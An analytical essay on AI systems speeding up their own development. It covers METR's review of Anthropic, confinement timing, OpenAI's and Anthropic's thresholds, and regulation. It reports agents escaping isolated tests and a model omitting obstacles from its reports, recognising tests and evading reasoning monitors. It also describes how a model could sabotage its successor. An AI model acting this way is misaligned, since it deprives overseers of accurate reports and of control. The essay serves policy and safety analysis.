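The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. This is direct evidence about the kind of work that Anthropic's index largely misses, but two questions are a very small sample. Agents that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. The researchers published the test in July, so it did not include the models that Anthropic finished training in the following months.

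The test is compatible with METR's estimate. A system that does all the engineering can save researchers a lot of time even if it can't work out what to do when an experiment fails. But the researchers still have to notice the failure and think of something better, and if AI doesn't improve at that part of the job, the time saved will eventually stop growing.

### What researchers expected

Many AI researchers foresaw something like this arrangement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

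Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI would first become very good at programming and then gradually take over AI research. Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages. In the first, AI speeds up individual researchers. In the second, it handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and in the third, it runs the whole research cycle. METR's findings put Anthropic mostly in the first stage and partly in the second.

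The participants generally accepted that AI could improve itself repeatedly, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers know more about the newest systems but also have more reason to believe that their work will change the world, so the disagreement doesn't show which group is right.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That figure reflects the views of people who study the subject more than those of the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as self-improvement and intelligence explosions, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Researchers who dismissed the idea would have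 been less likely to be invited, or to spend an hour discussing it.

Seventeen participants expected companies to increasingly keep systems with advanced programming or research skills for internal use, a forecast that already looks accurate. When Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research, 20 gave clear answers. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers. Those who expected internal use cited the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot also run experiments. Those who expected a release thought companies would need the revenue. Anthropic has sold some of its models and kept others internal, and METR needed the unreleased ones to see the full acceleration.

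### A faster pace and a self-sustaining loop

A company's progress can double in speed without setting off an intelligence explosion. The feedback loop sustains itself only if progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips. METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment. Even if METR is right, it studied a company with growing supplies of computing power, which is a poor guide to what would happen if those supplies stopped growing.

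A one-time boost to research effort can lose most of its effect on the pace of progress within a year. Consider a simple calculation in which r is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and new staff and chips triple both research effort and software efficiency every year. The calculation also assumes that software becomes twice as hard to improve each time its efficiency doubles. If AI tools then multiply research effort by 1.9 once, progress immediately becomes 1.9 times as fast. But the company also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so a year later the pace has fallen to about 1.2 times the old one.

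To hold progress at 1.9 times the old pace, AI's contribution to research effort would have to keep growing by about 2.7 times a year. Even then, the loop would not sustain itself. Each 1 percent gain in software efficiency would add slightly less than half a percent to research effort through better AI, while new people and chips supplied the rest. Under these assumptions, each 1 percent gain would have to add a full 1 percent to research effort for the loop to run without new people and chips.

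A second measurement in late 2027 could therefore help show whether AI's contribution is growing. If Anthropic's pace had fallen back towards 1.2 times its old pace, the tools of 2026 would look like a single useful invention. If it had stayed near 1.9, AI's contribution would probably have grown enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the work. If it had reached 3 or 4 while staff and computing power grew no faster than before, the loop would be getting stronger. An estimate of 2.4 would not show clearly whether the pace had risen, because the interval around the first estimate already runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

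The second measurement would also need harder tests. On the formula above, a model should score 98 percent on a test when a(C − D) equals 4, so a much better model could score only two points higher. The measurement should also include messy research, for example by repeating the experiment with unpublished papers on a few dozen questions instead of two.

A comparison between teams with and without the latest AI would be the most valuable additional evidence, but it is becoming hard to arrange. In August 2025, METR began a study that required software developers to do some of their work without AI. The following February, it reported that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The developers who stayed were probably those who gained least from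 AI, so the study would tend to understate its benefits.

A company could get around this by giving similar teams the same number of people and chips, limiting some teams to last year's model while the others use newer ones, and checking whether the gap in their progress widens over several rounds of improvement. A steadily widening gap would be much better evidence for a self-sustaining loop than another rise in the company's overall pace. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing in the weeks after METR's report. That analysis would be most useful if it separated what newer models contribute from what extra staff and chips contribute.

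## At what point confinement would have to begin

A developer could begin confining a powerful AI system before training it, during training, before its own staff start using it, or before releasing it to the public. If the aim is to confine the system before it acts, the choice depends on what counts as acting. Waiting until release would be enough only if nothing the system did earlier mattered. AI systems already do much of the research inside the companies that build them, so a system may have spent months working on its successor before its release.

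### Four possible starting points

Stopping before training prevents every harm the system could do, but it also gives up every benefit. The developer has to decide from a forecast, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist, and nobody finds out afterward whether the system would have been dangerous. A cheaper option is to build an isolated facility first and train the system inside it. If the system turns out to be safe, the developer has wasted the money spent on the facility but still has the project.

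Confinement that begins in training covers the period when a system acquires its abilities. Developers now train models partly by setting them tasks that involve writing programs, running them and using other software, so a model acts many times before it is finished. In 2026, agents from several developers reached outside systems from tests that the developers had meant to isolate, though none of the agents was a superintelligence. Isolating models during training is therefore already worthwhile, whatever one thinks about an intelligence explosion. However, an isolated model gets less practice with the live websites and business software that customers will want it to use.

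Isolating a finished model before internal deployment would let people examine it before it had access to the company's code, experiments or other models. It would also delay the model's use, and the delay matters more the faster a company develops new models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or about one every month or two. If it had isolated each of them for a month, its researchers would have been unable to use each model for much of the time it was the best they had.

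Waiting until just before public release is the least disruptive choice for the company, because it can use the model in the meantime. A check then can stop outsiders from misusing the model, but it does little about an intelligence explosion. None of Anthropic's three models was public when METR's assessment came out in November, yet The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes unreleased models as the source of the acceleration. A check just before their release would come after they had changed the company's research.

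### When research is the first consequential act

Suppose a company asks one model, A, to choose training data for the next model, B, and to write some of the tests that B has to pass. A has no internet connection and doesn't communicate with anyone outside the company. When the company releases B a few months later, A is still confined, but its choices now affect everyone who uses B. Chalmers similarly pointed out that a confined system's answers are useful only if they can change what people do. In this case the answer is another AI system, which the company always intended to release.

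OpenAI describes this risk in its documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released on November 17, 2026. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about how an experiment went. Such work might seem normal and harmless at first, but if nobody caught it, it could undermine the research and safety measures that the company uses for later models.

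OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. Such omissions in reports on safety experiments could lead people to trust a test that had not worked, even if the model did not intend to deceive them. OpenAI also saw more signs that the new model could tell when someone was testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. All of these behaviors would make an examination at any of the four moments less reliable.

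Whether ordinary human review of an AI system's work makes a box unnecessary depends partly on how much work there is to review. Suppose a model makes 10,000 changes to its successor's code and data, 1 percent of them are harmful, and reviewers catch 99 percent of the harmful ones. One harmful change gets through. If the next model makes a million changes and both percentages stay the same, a hundred get through. During an intelligence explosion the reviewers would probably do worse, because the same number of people would have far more to read, unless the company trusted an AI system to do the reviewing.

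The loop also makes the four moments overlap. If A works on B, then A's internal deployment comes before B's training, and a developer that wants to confine B from the beginning must already have confined A. A company whose models already help to build their successors therefore has no clear point at which to begin confinement. The nearest option is to begin before a new model does any research, which normally means before internal deployment but could mean earlier if staff use an unfinished version.

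Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring AI research to take place in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection, and to consider monitoring the riskiest experiments and being able to shut them down. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so the idea now comes partly from within the industry. Isolating the whole research environment, rather than one model at a time, deals with the overlap between one model and the next, since both are inside. It would make work harder for researchers who rely on outside data, software and colleagues, and it would not settle when a finished model may leave.

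Internal deployment also carries a political danger. A company could use a system much more capable than anything the public or the government knows about, and the few people who controlled it could gain a great deal of power before anyone noticed. Confining the system would not help, because the people misusing it would be the ones confining it. Only outsiders who knew what the company was doing internally could do much about it, and as recently as 2025 hardly any rules covered internal deployment.

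### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Developers have turned the explosion scenario into thresholds, levels of ability that oblige them, at least on paper, to act. OpenAI was early to do this. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. OpenAI warned there that an AI system might improve itself and so become better at improving itself, and that the resulting burst of progress "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

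The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined two levels of AI self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. A model is Critical if it can carry out AI research entirely by itself. The two signs of this are an agent that does research better than the best human scientists, and a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months.

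At High, the 2025 framework required stronger security around the model. At Critical, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had worked out safeguards good enough for that level, so only the Critical rule could stop a system before it was finished.

The sign based on speed would come late. If each generation takes four weeks and OpenAI waits three months to be sure that the pace will last, it will have built about three more generations before it recognises that it has crossed the line. The appearance of a superhuman research agent could give an earlier warning, provided that OpenAI's tests can detect one and the agent does its best on them.

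OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the first model it has deployed externally with that rating. An unreleased model may have reached High earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside Astra, did not reach High. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI used five tests. The two easier ones are working out why an OpenAI experiment failed and writing a small program that speeds up a calculation on an OpenAI chip. The three harder ones are cutting the time needed to train NanoGPT, improving a trained language model on a fixed budget, and building a model for a data-science competition.

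Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra's gain on the NanoGPT test a huge jump. He doubts that the five tests give a great picture by themselves, but thinks they are good enough when combined with what the company has learned from using the model. This is sensible, but the company gains that experience by deploying the model internally, so it gets some of the evidence about whether a model needs confinement only after confinement should have begun.

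The rating did not lead to confinement in any ordinary sense. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened containment in its internal training and evaluation, and tightened access to versions of the model that refuse fewer requests. Its staff had already been using the model under various controls. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers the model to customers for their "hardest projects", with input and output prices 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra's.

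This makes some sense, because if the danger is that a model will help build its successor, selling it to lawyers and accountants adds relatively little risk, though other developers could also use it for AI research. But by the same reasoning, the important decision was to let OpenAI's own researchers use it. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for admitting to the High rating but does not expect its precautions to be enough when it matters most.

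### Anthropic's line and METR's review

Anthropic bases its threshold on the pace of research rather than on a comparison between a model and an assistant. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Rodriguez explains that the threshold is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

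The factor of two is much lower than the factor of five in OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical, although the two companies measure progress differently. A company with the 1.9-fold speedup that METR estimated for Anthropic would be just below the first threshold and far below the second.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but it gave METR a private version that was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than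 two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, though it helps only if the company responds to it.

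METR had been less satisfied in an earlier review. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion, though that doesn't show the risk was high. By November METR had seen far more of Anthropic's internal data and agreed that the risk from the July models was low, which suggests that outside reviewers can also reassure people.

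Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, goes further. Mowshowitz quotes her as concluding, after reading her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy, that the company seemed to have passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that Anthropic's coming analysis would cover where the company stands against the policy and its new safety and security steps.

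A difference of 0.03 can't separate a safe model from a dangerous one, especially when the estimates are so uncertain. The threshold works better as a reason to start preparing than as the exact point at which to act. If a company needs six months to improve its security, and its pace might reach the threshold within the next year, it should begin now rather than wait for a reading of exactly 2.

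A model that reached Anthropic's line would not be confined, and staff could still use it for research. Protection against theft would provide some containment by making the model harder to copy out of the company, and monitoring might reveal that something had gone wrong. The policy is also easy to change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the 2026 version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks its most meaningful parts are the regular risk reports, a published safety roadmap, and the chance for the chief executive, the board and others to veto big advances in capability. A veto before internal deployment could amount to confinement, but no one is obliged to issue one.

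### What California requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is unusual in dealing directly with a developer's use of its own models. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it. These developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

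The law therefore applies at the right moment for the explosion scenario, but it requires disclosure, not isolation. A developer can comply by explaining how it handles internal use and then doing what it said. The state can fine a company up to a million dollars for a violation, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

Much depends on what companies choose to put in their frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, who says that Anthropic supplemented its main policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei, in his reply to Calvin, included SB 53 in a list of things to Anthropic's credit. Both men have a point, because a company can back a law on internal deployment and still write itself lenient rules under it.

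Outside inspection could make such rules stricter, but for now it depends on the companies. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that this access rests on company policy and that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, a power banks do not have over their examiners' public findings.

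### Slowing down instead

Slowing AI research would leave more time at each of the four moments. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. He wanted safety measures to catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed.

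Suppose a thorough examination of a new model takes three months however fast research is going. At the old pace, the examiners finish three months behind the newest work. At twice the pace, they finish the equivalent of six months behind, and at ten times the pace, two and a half years. Their report would then describe a model long out of use. Automated research would tend to make progress fastest in the period when the most extreme risks emerge, which Davidson told Transformer is when it is "most important to go slowly and cautiously".

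A slowdown also suits people who doubt that confinement would work, because they can use the extra time to work on the system's aims. But slower research does not restrict the models that already exist. If Anthropic stopped all training, its staff would still be working with its unreleased models, and those models would keep whatever access they have.

The harder problem is getting rivals to slow down together. METR found that Anthropic sped up during the months when its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. This is awkward for him but not necessarily hypocritical, since he was proposing a joint effort and most of the acceleration came before his essay. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had little reason to slow down alone and fall behind.

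Chan and colleagues suggest a speed limit on growth in AI capabilities, international agreements to pace progress, and tools, developed in advance, for verifying those agreements. Enforcing a speed limit would require a way to measure speed. If the limit were one and a half times the old pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic could not show for certain whether the company was obeying it, even after 11 weeks inside the company. A rule that every new model must spend a fixed time in isolation before researchers use it would be easier to check, because an inspector would only need to know when training ended and when the model's first research job began. It would also slow the loop by adding the same delay to every round. A company that adopted the rule alone would lose that time to its rivals.
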